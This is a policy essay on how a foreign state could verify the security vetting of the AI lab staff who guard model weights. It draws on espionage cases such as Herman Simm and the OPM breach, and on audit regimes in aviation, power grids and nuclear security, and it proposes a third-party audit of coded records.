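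During such an inspection, the inspector can read the national rules on clearances, visit a registry that stores NATO documents, check that everyone on its access list has a current clearance, and look at the locks and computers. She does not open the vetting files to decide whether each person deserved a clearance.

States therefore do let outsiders inspect parts of their vetting systems. However, NATO's members agreed on common standards first, and they mostly worry about the same foreign intelligence services. They can also protect themselves more simply, by withholding their most sensitive secrets even from allies whose certificates they accept. *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany carefully filter the intelligence they give to NATO.

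### The official who ran the clearances

Estonia joined NATO in March 2004, and Herman Simm set up its National Security Authority in the defence ministry. *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010) explains that he decided who could see which documents and managed the background checks on officials. He had been working for Russian intelligence since at least 1995.

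Estonia's allies could not have learned this from its certificates, because a certificate that Simm's office issued correctly looked the same as one from an honest office. Inspectors who checked his rules and access lists might well have found everything in order.

He also gave Russia something close to an audit of judgments. Schmid and Ulrich report that he had to answer up to 60 questions about each candidate, including questions about hobbies and any weakness for cars, women or alcohol. According to the Estonian-Canadian news site eesti.ca, his office handled clearances for military, security and intelligence staff, and his Russian handlers wanted him to identify people they might recruit. Host states fear that a foreign auditor would use vetting files for the same purpose.

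The accounts of the damage conflict. Schmid and Ulrich cite a classified 141-page NATO report that called Simm the most damaging spy in the alliance's history. They add that he passed Moscow a disc, given out at a counterespionage conference in 2006, that named every Russian known or suspected to be spying for NATO. A year before their account, Lobjakas reported that officials believed Simm had not exposed any agents. The head of Estonia's security police described the damage as "fragmentary" and said that no system would need rebuilding from scratch. A German official had called the case a "catastrophe", according to Fox News' *Russian Spy in NATO May Have Passed U.S. Missile Shield Secrets*.

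Estonian officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage. The best-known detail about the disc, that it reached Vladimir Putin's desk, comes from Simm's handler, who also told Simm that Russia had made him a general and admitted at their last meeting that the rank had never existed. The NATO report is better evidence, but the public knows it only through the press.

Reading Simm's own file might have helped, since there were things in his past to ask about. He had been a colonel in the Soviet police, and had lost his job as head of Estonia's national police after about six months over corruption allegations, which he denied. Lobjakas adds that Simm owned about half a dozen properties and a collection of expensive paintings, and that nobody had questioned how he paid for them. An outside assessor might have been more suspicious than his colleagues, but a Soviet career was common among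 senior Estonians of his age, including the prime minister at the time.

The strongest vetting systems have failed too. Aldrich Ames, who also lived beyond his salary, sold secrets to Moscow from inside the CIA for about nine years, even though the agency had full access to his file. The Simm case is therefore better evidence of how much depends on the office that issues the certificates than of any special weakness in accepting them.

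### What NATO did about Simm

A counterintelligence investigation caught Simm. Schmid and Ulrich say that it began in May 2008 and that the German foreign intelligence service and the FBI joined it, though it is unclear what first raised suspicion. Estonian police arrested him that September, and a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison in February 2009.

NATO and the EU sent investigators to Tallinn, led by the NATO Office of Security, which also inspects members' systems. In 2009 the alliance also withdrew the accreditation of two Russian diplomats at its headquarters, according to the Associated Press (2019). Estonia had to review its earlier decisions. *Simm sold 3,000 pages of intelligence to the Russians*, in Maclean's, mentioned a continuing investigation into the people to whom Simm had issued clearances.

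There is no public sign that NATO stopped accepting Estonian certificates or gained a right to read its members' vetting files. Leaving the arrangement unchanged was probably sensible, because shutting Estonia out would have damaged the alliance too, and any member that no longer trusted Estonia could quietly share less. Lobjakas expected the case to strengthen the older members' doubts about the newer ones.

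### Washington's offer to the labs

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum offering AI companies government help with security. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) stresses that the scheme is voluntary. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to set up partnerships with willing companies.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the things the partnerships "may include", along with sharing threat intelligence and testing defences together. The agencies could therefore carry out the order without vetting anyone, and the memorandum does not explain how vetting help would work.

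Full clearances would not suit every lab employee. SEAD-4 mainly covers people who work for or on behalf of the federal government, or who need access to its secrets. A researcher who protects the weights of a purely commercial model may do neither. The United States also reserves clearances for its citizens, with limited exceptions. If an agreement required all sixty people with weight access to hold a clearance, an American lab would have to move many of its foreign researchers, including green card holders, to other work.

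Some lab staff already need clearances because their employers work for the government. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, a job advertisement, describes someone who verifies clearances, arranges classified visits and keeps "audit-ready records" in government databases. OpenAI would prefer someone who already holds Top Secret eligibility. The specialist also supports self-inspections and reviews by government customers, so OpenAI is already preparing for American officials to audit its records on these staff. A foreign auditor could not simply join these reviews, because the databases belong to the US government and the specialist has a duty to protect what she knows.

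For everyone else, the government could run a lighter check and, as Just Security proposes, give the lab only a recommendation. The lab would send a name, and an agency would compare it with what American intelligence knows.

This could improve the vetting considerably. An agency may know that a researcher's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service, which a lab's security team would be unlikely to discover. The lab also could not leak a finding it never received. But a researcher who lost access because of a bad recommendation might be worse off. SEAD-4 requires at least some review when an agency denies a clearance, but NSPM-11 creates no right to one after an unfavourable recommendation alone.

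The same arrangement would leave less for a foreign auditor to see. A lab that does its own investigation of the researcher can show the auditor at least some of its work, or explain why it was satisfied. If it has instead received a one-line recommendation, it can show only the line and its date. It could not explain the reasoning, so the auditor would have to ask an American intelligence agency.

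NSPM-11 also requires the Director of National Intelligence, who would help set up the partnerships, to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI. A rival such as China might therefore suspect that the agencies vetting a lab's staff were also asking some of those employees to help collect it. The agencies would be even less willing to let Chinese officials see their files.

The lab could limit the loss by keeping its own vetting records separate from the government's intelligence check. Its records would cover identity, references, training, declared foreign contacts and the dates of each step, and a foreign auditor could inspect redacted copies. The government would still run the intelligence check and would issue a certificate for that part alone. American arms-export rules already give foreign firms a similar choice between relying on a government clearance and screening their own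 staff.

### Certificates between rivals

Rival states have accepted each other's personnel without reading their security files. Under the New START nuclear treaty, Russia and the United States exchanged lists of inspectors, and each could object to names on the other's. But the state that received a list decided whom to let into its own bases. In an agreement on AI weights, the verifying state would be accepting a promise about people inside a foreign lab.

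A NATO member that doubts an ally's certificates can stop sending it secrets, but a verifying state has nothing to withhold from the host because the weights already belong to a company there. This difference matters more than any lack of goodwill. The verifying state could refuse to certify its own labs' staff in return, or leave the agreement, but neither step would make the weights safer.

A certificate would be most believable where the two states want the same thing. Neither wants a criminal group or a third country to steal the lab's weights, so the host state has good reason to vet the sixty people properly, whether or not a rival is watching. A certificate would also make it harder for the host state to deny responsibility if an engineer it had vouched for by name later stole the weights.

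A clearance certificate would be nearly worthless if the host state itself meant to cheat. SEAD-4 requires clearance holders to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States". If Washington secretly ordered a lab to copy its weights to a military programme in breach of the agreement, the staff with the best clearances might be the most willing to do it. A Chinese certificate would give Washington no better protection against a similar order from Beijing.

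The two states could make certificates more informative by adding the date of the last investigation and a list of completed steps. This would bring a certificate closer to an audit of records, with little harm to the person. The verifying state would learn much more about the quality of the vetting if certificates also included SEAD-4's exceptions. But a foreign intelligence service could then see a waiver or a condition next to an engineer's name and learn that she had a problem worth looking into, so the host state would almost certainly refuse.

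Inspectors could also visit the host's vetting agency, as NATO's do. They would gain little from auditing its rules, since SEAD-4 is public. They might compare the sixty certificates with the agency's database on a screen that showed only names, levels and dates. This would catch a lab that had forged a certificate or failed to report an expired one, but not a dishonest agency, because the agency controls the database.

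Even the simplest certificate has to identify its holder so that the verifying state can match it to the person who enters the enclave. Sixty certificates modelled on the American ones would give that state's intelligence service the name, date of birth, nationality and employer of sixty people.

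## A list of cleared staff as a list of targets

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most of the federal government's background investigations, disclosed the largest known theft of vetting records. The theft covered far more than sixty people, and the records held more about each person than a certificate would show. But its aftermath is the best public evidence of what a foreign intelligence service can do with such records, though much remains guesswork.

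### What the thieves took

According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, the thieves copied background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were their spouses or live-in partners. About 5.6 million records included fingerprints, and some included findings from investigators' interviews. In a related theft, hackers took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, most of whom were also among the 21.5 million.

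Many of the files contained an SF-86, the questionnaire that the SL5 draft would have labs imitate. It asks about relatives, close foreign contacts, foreign travel, unpaid debts, gambling losses, drug use and some kinds of mental-health treatment. Lying on the form is a crime, and applicants who conceal something can lose the clearance, so some had probably told the government things they hadn't told their families.

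OPM treated the breach mainly as identity theft. It gave applicants and their partners free credit monitoring and insurance, but not the other relatives, friends and referees named on the forms, because most of their details were already public. This makes sense as protection against fraud, but a recruiter would care more about the connection between two people. A phone directory might give a man's address in Tehran, but only the form would show that his sister has an American clearance.

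A congressional report blamed the theft on two hacking groups, Axiom and Deep Panda, according to Federal News Network. Security researchers link both to China. In 2020, Attorney General William Barr publicly blamed China for the theft, though the Chinese government has denied responsibility.

### Documented harm and inferred harm

The direct costs are well documented. The government paid for years of identity protection and, with a contractor, agreed to a $63 million settlement with victims. The harm to intelligence officers is much less certain, because most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

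The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn several officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. OPM did not hold the CIA's own vetting records, but it held those of State Department staff. Chinese intelligence could therefore compare the embassy's diplomats with the stolen files and look more closely at anyone missing from them. The withdrawal shows that the CIA took this danger seriously, but not that China had identified anyone.

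A month earlier, two US officials had told the Los Angeles Times that foreign services had combined the OPM files with other stolen data and exposed a network of American engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover officers. If the report is right, this case is the closest parallel to an AI lab's staff, but no government has published evidence for it.

Former officials told Foreign Policy that Chinese intelligence began quickly identifying undercover CIA officers arriving in Africa and Europe in about 2013. The thieves did not copy the background files until mid-2014, so those files cannot explain the earliest cases, though stolen travel records might.

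Other claims go beyond the public evidence. *The OPM Data Breach*, published by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority in September 2016, concluded that the damage to the intelligence community "will never be truly known", according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of 'Cyber Hygiene' Led to OPM Hack*. Joel Brenner, a former senior lawyer at the National Security Agency, called the data "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service", according to Inverse. Both judgments are plausible, but the committee's majority was also criticizing an administration of the other party. No public prosecution appears to have traced a recruitment or blackmail attempt to the files. That is weak evidence that none happened, since both governments would have reasons to keep such an attempt secret.

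The committee also found that OPM's leaders had neglected basic security despite years of warnings from the agency's inspector general. A host state that handed over a list of lab staff would therefore have to trust the verifying state's computer security as well as its intentions, because a third country could steal the list.

### What a recruiter needs to know

A foreign intelligence officer who wants someone to copy a model's weights has three things to do.

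1. Find a person with access. Most of a lab's employees cannot copy the weights, however senior they are.
2. Find a motive or a pressure point, such as debt, resentment, ambition, loyalty to another country, or parents whom that country's police could visit.
3. Make contact in a way that seems harmless, perhaps by offering a consulting job or an invitation to speak.

Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence, found people with clearances without using stolen records. He advertised jobs at a fake consulting firm and received more than 400 CVs, mostly from American military and government staff with clearances. His handlers told him to find out who was unhappy at work or short of money. The applicants had given him their names and careers, but he had to talk to them to learn about their troubles.

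The more a host state discloses, the less of this work a recruiter has to do.

| What the foreign service receives | Finding who has access | Finding a motive | Making contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | Narrows 5,000 employees to sixty | Little help | Usually enough to find an online profile |
| Names with access level | Also picks out those with the most control over the weights | Little more | Helps in writing an offer that fits the person's job |
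| Full vetting files | As above, with a work history | Debts, relatives abroad, and any doubts the assessor recorded | Private phone numbers, and friends who could make an introduction |

A clearance certificate would give a recruiter more than a name, because it usually includes nationality and place of birth. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals With Acting As Agents Of The PRC* describes a 2025 case in which prosecutors alleged that one of the two men obtained photographs of a noticeboard at a US Navy recruiting station in California and apparently sent them to a Chinese intelligence officer. The board listed new recruits' names and home towns, and most had given China as their home. This information was not secret, but it could help identify recruits who might have family there.

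### Approaches through networking sites

Intelligence recruiters often make first contact on LinkedIn. In 2021 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British people over the previous five years. In October 2023, around the time of a meeting of intelligence chiefs in California about protecting new technology, including AI, MI5's head, Ken McCallum, estimated that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. In November 2025 MI5 warned members of Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles of supposed headhunters, which it said Chinese intelligence was using to approach people who worked in Parliament.

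These figures show that a first message takes very little effort to send. They count approaches, and MI5 has not said how many succeeded. The two totals also cover different things, so comparing them does not show that the problem doubled in two years.

In February 2017, a supposed headhunter contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in Virginia who was behind on his mortgage, on LinkedIn. The headhunter put him in touch with a man who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank. Mallory flew to Shanghai twice, came back with a phone set up for secret messages, and accepted $25,000. A jury convicted him in 2018, and he was later sentenced to 20 years in prison for conspiring to pass on defence secrets. The recruiters did not need a list to find him because his career was visible online, but they could have used a vetting file that mentioned his debts to decide when to contact him.

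Recruiters can also make contact through ordinary business. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, worked for Twitter with prominent users in the Middle East while the company was courting Saudi leaders. Prosecutors told a jury that an aide to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman recruited him, beginning with a luxury watch. They said he received $300,000 and "a shopping list of Twitter users" to track, according to Bloomberg News' *Twitter Spy Trial Exposes Betrayal of Saudi Arabia Dissidents* (2022). The jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an illegal foreign agent and on other charges. The Saudi government wanted information on its dissidents and critics, according to the US Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Abouammo was useful because he could look up users' private details, and his job gave Saudi officials a normal reason to meet him.

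### The recording device at OpenAI

The most relevant recent case at an AI lab is still in court, and much of this account is allegation. On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI security team found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the FBI accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in 2025, of planting it. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

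OpenAI says it restricted his access and put him on leave while the FBI investigated. The FBI says cameras filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October, though it is unclear whether the restrictions were in place by then. Agents arrested him on 9 October, according to most accounts.

Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* quotes a court filing in which prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. They say the royal told him about a Saudi AI initiative, repeatedly tried to recruit him for it and asked when he would leave OpenAI. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100". He also said he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested.

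The filing claims that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, The Indian Express reports. It does not allege that the royal asked him to plant the device or steal anything, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant's contacts with Saudi prince*.

The case against him is now narrower than the early coverage suggested. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. They also said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond,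 saying that "there is no spy story" before the court at that point. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

If the messages are genuine, the Saudi royal did not need a list of cleared staff, because Alfozan's public profiles showed his employer and job. Trying to hire him was not in itself a crime. The royal still had to ask when Alfozan might leave, and learned that it depended on Alfozan's stock.

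Anyone who read good vetting files could answer that question for all sixty people with access to the weights. If Alfozan had been covered by the SL5 draft's rule on reporting foreign contacts and had reported the messages, an auditor from a third country could have learned from his file that Saudi Arabia was courting him and that he seemed willing to go. An entry that helps a lab protect itself would also help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach.

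### China's limits on travel

China has tried to limit foreigners' chances to approach its researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain one and use the case in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, had limited some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports.

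Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the first described advice rather than a formal ban. They suggest the caution extends to people outside the classified posts where Chinese secrecy law already restricts travel. A government that discourages its researchers from attending a conference in California would be reluctant to send Washington a list of its most important ones. Sudden travel limits can also reveal who is important, because people easily notice when a well-known researcher stops appearing abroad.

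### What a list adds to public profiles

Refusing to name famous scientists probably protects little, because they sign papers, speak at conferences and describe their jobs on LinkedIn, and any intelligence service could list them within a week. A host state has a stronger reason to withhold the names of people with access to the model weights. They may include storage engineers and security administrators who have never published a paper, and they may not include a well-known researcher who has no permission to copy the weights.

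An official list would also save a recruiter from approaching the wrong people. This example assumes that one in ten of the same lab's 5,000 employees would report a suspicious approach.

- A recruiter who chose employees at random would need about 82 approaches, on average, to reach the first person with access. Someone would almost certainly report one of them.
- If public profiles narrowed the search to 500 people, including all sixty, the average would fall to about eight. The chance of at least one report over eight approaches would be 57 percent.
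- With the list, the first approach would reach someone with access, and the chance of a report would be 10 percent.

On these assumptions, an intelligence service could narrow down its targets mostly from public profiles, but the list would still make a large difference. It would help a service that plans to spend a year befriending a single engineer, and so must choose carefully, more than one that sends thousands of low-effort messages and doesn't mind if some people report them.

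If the lab sent an updated list every quarter, the verifying state would also see who had just gained or lost access. Someone who lost access might have changed jobs, or might be angry about it and willing to talk. As in Beijing, a missing name could also be revealing. If a government counterintelligence officer worked undercover in the lab's enclave, leaving her off the list could expose her to anyone who compared it with the entry logs. Including her would require the host state to give a false account of her job.

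### Why treaty inspectors go on lists

Arms-control treaties suggest that rivals can exchange such names safely. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each list up to 300 inspectors. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention sends every member the names, nationalities and ranks of its proposed inspectors, and a member can reject any of them. Governments accept this even though the lists show other states exactly whom to watch.

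The host must identify an inspector before letting her in, and she openly represents her government or organization. She travels with a team, usually has legal protection similar to a diplomat's, and goes home after a short stay. She may know secrets about how her side inspects, but she cannot launch a missile or remove a warhead.

A lab's sixty cleared staff are more like the officers who guarded the base's warheads or controlled its missiles. New START did not require either country to name those officers or show how it had vetted them. The two sides could count weapons without that information.

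An agreement on model weights could safely copy the treaty practice for auditors. The verifying state would send the auditors' names in advance, and the host state could reject anyone it suspected of working for an intelligence service. The names of the lab's staff could stay on a view-only list that never left the building, although an auditor could probably memorize sixty names over a few visits.

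## Outside auditors of vetting at airports and power grids

A third-party auditor, belonging to neither the lab nor the verifying state, could read the sixty people's records and report only a conclusion. If the verifying state trusted that auditor, it would not need even a view-only list of names. Airports and power grids already have a similar arrangement for employees who could do great damage from inside, such as baggage handlers and control-room engineers. In both industries, auditors from outside the country sometimes check that vetting happened, but they do not decide whether each person deserved to pass.

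### What 193 states agreed on

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets rules for aviation security in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The annex has covered pre-employment checks since 1997. According to ICAO's *Amendments Adopted 2019*, a later amendment revised the rules on background checks to strengthen protection against insiders.

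ICAO's *Annex 17 Aviation Security* (2022) requires each state to ensure that people pass a background check before they carry out security controls, enter a restricted area of an airport unescorted, or see sensitive security information. The state's aviation-security authority decides how often to repeat the check. Anyone found unsuitable must lose access immediately.

The annex defines a background check as a check of identity and previous experience, including criminal history and other relevant security information, "in accordance with national legislation". One state could search intelligence databases while another accepted a police certificate, and both could comply. This freedom probably helped 193 states accept a common rule, but it also leaves an international auditor with no agreed standard for judging that a particular baggage handler should have failed the check.

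### How ICAO audits a state

ICAO launched its Universal Security Audit Programme in 2002. Its auditors mainly test whether a government properly supervises its own airports. ICAO's Annex 17 requires each government to run its own audits and inspections, using trained staff who are independent of the people they inspect and have authority to obtain all relevant information.

According to ICAO's *The Audit Process*, a state learns the dates of its audit four to six months in advance. It signs a memorandum of understanding if it has not already done so, fills in a questionnaire and compliance checklists, and sends documents. If the audit is on site, the audit team visits one or more airports. ICAO sends the state a confidential report within 60 days, and the state then has 60 days to reply with a plan to correct any problems.

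An auditor testing the rule on background checks could start with the national law, then ask an airport's pass office to show that staff were checked before they received passes. Auditors can also visit agencies other than the aviation authority. The Nation's *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand's aviation security standards* (2025) describes a two-week audit that covered the Immigration Bureau, the customs department and airports in Bangkok and Chiang Mai.

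Other governments see very little of the results. ICAO keeps the report and all the audit papers under physical controls and releases them only to the audited state. ICAO's *USAP Principles* give other members access to a secure website with charts showing how well the state supervises aviation security and how far it complies with Annex 17. Those members may also ask the state for its results, but the annex only recommends that the state share them, as far as this is "consistent with its sovereignty". A state can publicize a good result itself, as Oman's CAA did in *Oman Records Strong Performance in Aviation Security Compliance* (2025), four months after the auditors left.

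ICAO tells other states more when it finds a serious failure. Auditors raise a "significant security concern" if a government lets flights continue even though a critical control, such as the one on access to restricted areas, has failed and created an immediate risk. According to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*, a committee must confirm the concern, and the state receives written notice within 15 days of the debriefing. The state then has at most 15 days to act. If it does not fix the problem, ICAO tells every member that the concern exists, without giving details.

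The prospect of disclosure seems to prompt some governments to act. ICAO (2025) reported that from 2022 to 2024, states dealt with 17 preliminary concerns before publication. But 24 concerns remained unresolved in 11 states at the end of 2024, so some governments evidently tolerate the embarrassment.

ICAO carried out 84 audits in those three years, 13 of which only reviewed documents. It audited both China and the United States in 2023. This is encouraging for an AI agreement because both countries accepted an outside audit of a system that includes staff vetting. However, the public record does not show how closely the auditors looked at vetting in either country.

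States asked to postpone about 30 percent of ICAO's audits, often at short notice. An AI lab with gaps in its vetting records could use a few extra months to fill them. Governments' own quality control was the weakest part of aviation-security oversight worldwide, and ICAO rated its implementation at 56 percent. ICAO depends on those controls at every airport its team does not visit. An auditor of AI labs who relied on the host state's inspectors would have the same problem.

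### American assessors at foreign airports

The United States also sends its own people to assess foreign airports. A 1985 law requires the government to assess security at those with direct flights to the country, with Annex 17 as the minimum standard. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) now covers roughly 300 of them.

TSA assessors need the host government's consent to assess a foreign airport. They watch how the airport controls access, interview officials and look at documents. They can see whether a guard checks a cleaner's pass and ask how she got it, but they have no right to read her police or intelligence file. TSA gives its findings to the host government and keeps the details from the public.

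If an airport fails, its government normally gets 90 days to correct the problem. If the problem remains, the United States publishes the airport's name and airlines must warn their passengers. It can also restrict or stop flights, and it need not wait 90 days if the danger is immediate. In December 2018 it issued a public warning about Manila's main airport, and it withdrew the warning the following year.

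TSA's assessments are closer than ICAO's to what a verifying state would want, because TSA employs the assessors and its government can punish a failure. Banning flights from a failing airport to the United States also removes the risk that one of them will bring a bomb there. No penalty on a lab would make badly guarded weights safe in the same way.

### Seven years of criminal records

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes reliability standards for the continent's power grid. NERC's *CIP-004-7* covers people with electronic or unescorted physical access to the more important control systems.

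A power company must confirm each person's identity and check her criminal history for the previous seven years. The check covers where she lives now and anywhere else she lived for at least six months in that period. The company must repeat the check at least every seven years and make sure contractors' staff go through the same process.

The company decides which convictions matter. One company could refuse an engineer convicted of fraud and another could accept her, and both would comply if they followed their written criteria. The standard does not require anyone to ask about debts, relatives abroad or foreign contacts. If a full seven-year check is impossible, the company must check as much as it can and record why it could not do the rest. For an engineer who moved from abroad two years ago, five years might go unchecked. An AI lab that hires worldwide would have many such gaps.

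CIP-004-7 is stricter about access. Every quarter, a company must verify that everyone with active access has an authorization record. NERC suggests doing this by comparing the list of authorized people with a system-generated list of accounts. When someone loses their job, the company must end their remote access and their right to enter unescorted within 24 hours.

A lab could adopt these rules with little difficulty, and they would help expose undeclared staff. If the lab had declared sixty people, the quarterly comparison would reveal a sixty-first account on the same system, but not a copy of the weights on a system the lab had never declared.

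### How grid auditors check the checks

Six regional bodies audit power companies on NERC's behalf. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) describes how they request evidence in two stages. The company first provides its written procedures and complete lists of the equipment, people and other items within the audit's scope. The auditors then choose a sample from the lists and ask for detailed evidence about only that sample. The company uploads this evidence to a secure store.

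Suppose an auditor's sample includes a control-room operator. She wants proof that the company confirmed his identity and finished his criminal-history check before giving him access, and that the check is less than seven years old. If the check found an old conviction, she can ask whether the company applied its own criteria, but the standard gives her no basis for overriding the company's decision.

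This is an audit of records, and it takes some judgment. ReliabilityFirst's *How to Excel at a CIP Audit* (2023), written by one of the six regional bodies, tells companies to expect auditors with "a questioning mind". An auditor might reasonably doubt forty certificates with identical wording and the same date. But she is checking only the certificates, so an operator who takes foreign money would pass if his certificate were perfect.

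In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against a US power company for 127 violations of its security standards, but withheld the company's name for security reasons. Journalists soon identified it as Duke Energy. An auditor of AI labs would have even more trouble keeping a name secret, because each country has only a few frontier labs.

### Canada keeps the final decision

An older article in Power Magazine says the regional bodies covered nearly all the electricity supplied in the United States and Canada, as well as part of Baja California in Mexico. The countries share a strong interest because their grids connect. The blackout of August 2003 began in Ohio and cut power to much of Ontario.

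NERC cannot impose its standards on Canada, where provincial authorities decide which ones apply. In January 2023, for example, Quebec's reliability coordinator filed the text of NERC's *CIP-004-7* with the province's energy regulator. British Columbia's regulator has used the Utah-based western regional body to monitor compliance, but still decides whether a company broke the rules. An American organization can therefore examine evidence about how Canadian workers are vetted, under authority that a Canadian regulator gave it and can withdraw.

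CIP-004-7 also exempts equipment at sites overseen by Canada's nuclear regulator and some American nuclear systems that have their own federal regulator. An AI agreement could similarly leave classified projects to the host state's security agency, but the verifying state would then have to rely on that agency.

Canada is probably the best working precedent for a cross-border audit of vetting records. The precedent's main weakness is that the two countries are allies and the auditors see almost nothing that an intelligence service would want. A criminal-history check reveals much less about a person than an interview about her relatives in Tehran.

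### Nuclear experts by invitation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run voluntary advisory missions on the physical protection of nuclear material since 1995. When a government invites a mission, the IAEA brings in experts from other countries to compare that government's laws and practices with international guidance. The guidance recommends that states set rules for checking the trustworthiness of people with access to nuclear material, so the experts can review those rules and suggest improvements.

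The host decides which sites the experts visit and whether anyone else sees their report. Some governments, including Canada's, have published a version of theirs. The United States hosted a mission in 2013 and China in 2017, so both have let foreign experts comment on how they guard against insiders in an industry at least as sensitive as AI.

A mission of outside experts, invited by the government, would be a sensible first step for AI labs. The experts could audit the vetting rules without reading anyone's file, and an honest government might learn something from the audit. But a government that meant to cheat would show them its best lab or not invite them.

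### Who would appoint an auditor for AI labs

States in bilateral arms-control treaties have usually inspected each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the other party 95 percent of the time, while multilateral ones used an international institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. They recommend a new institution for a multilateral AI treaty, partly because governments would find it harder to dismiss its conclusions as political.

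Even when only two states are involved, it makes sense for a separate institution to inspect vetting records, because an inspector from the other state might also be trying to recruit lab staff as spies. The two governments could set up a small permanent office, pay for it equally, and staff it with people from third countries. Each government could reject candidates, as under New START. Labs would have no say in which auditors came, and auditors could not work for a lab until several years after they had inspected it.

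Pay would be less of a problem than for other kinds of AI inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that inspectors at existing treaty bodies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Most of the work here would suit former security-clearance investigators, whom labs are unlikely to offer such salaries. The office would still need a few engineers good enough to tell whether a lab's list of accounts was complete, and they would be the hardest to recruit and keep.

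Someone would also have to vet the auditors. An auditor's own government could certify her, but the certificate would be only as reliable as the office that issued it, as Estonia's allies learned from Herman Simm. Both parties could also run their own checks on her. No check could completely rule out a corrupt auditor, so the agreement should limit what one could take away.

### What the auditor may read and report

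The table shows one way to do this. Two auditors from different countries would work together in a room at the lab, without phones or cameras.

| Material | What the auditor reads | What stays covered |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting policy | The whole text | Details of investigative methods |
| Everyone with weight access | A coded list, with account and door logs that use the same codes | Names, photographs and job titles |
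| Vetting steps, for a sample of people | The date of each step and proof that it took place | Answers, interview notes and findings |
| The decision to grant access | The date, and confirmation that an authorized assessor made it | The assessor's reasons |
| Any intelligence check by the government | A certificate with a date | Everything else |

The auditor would then report a single sentence to both governments, such as "Everyone with access to the covered weights between January and June completed the agreed checks beforehand, with two exceptions." If she had checked only a sample, the sentence would have to give the sample's size. She could also report that the lab had failed, or that she could not tell whether it had passed. As in the PCAOB's inspections, missing evidence should count as a failure unless the lab produces it within a fixed time.

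The auditor's report should state how many people's records the host state refused to open. If that number rose from two to thirty from one audit to the next, the verifying state would have good reason to ask why. The report should not call the staff trustworthy, since the auditor would have no grounds for saying so.

### Capture, leaks and refusals

The host state would have many ways to influence the auditor. It issues her visa, and its police can follow her. The lab prepares everything she reads, and if she depended on its goodwill to finish on time, she might accept an explanation she should have questioned. Auditors from third countries would be less exposed to career pressure, but their governments might want chips or model access from the host.

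Short notice would help. ICAO gives four to six months, which may suit a government gathering laws and questionnaires but would give a lab time to carry out missed checks and backdate them. Alternatively, the lab could give the office a sealed copy of its vetting log every month, so that the office could detect later changes.

The agreement should also allow inspections without requiring either government to accuse the other first. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to demand formal challenge inspections of suspected violators with great-power patrons. For AI, they propose inspections triggered automatically by unusual computing activity. For vetting, a mismatch between the account list and the authorization list could trigger a visit.

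Leaks to the verifying state are a more serious danger. In January 1999 US officials acknowledged that American intelligence officers had worked under cover on UN weapons-inspection teams in Iraq. An international office can also lose secrets to hackers. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to hack the wireless network of the chemical-weapons inspectorate in The Hague, and expelled them. A host state could reasonably assume that anything on the AI office's computers would reach a hostile intelligence service within a few years.

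Coded records make such a leak much less harmful. A thief who stole sixty codes and several hundred dates would learn little about anyone in particular, although he might match a start date to a public profile. The covered answers would never leave the lab. As with any audit of records, though, the auditors would not notice a lazy assessor.

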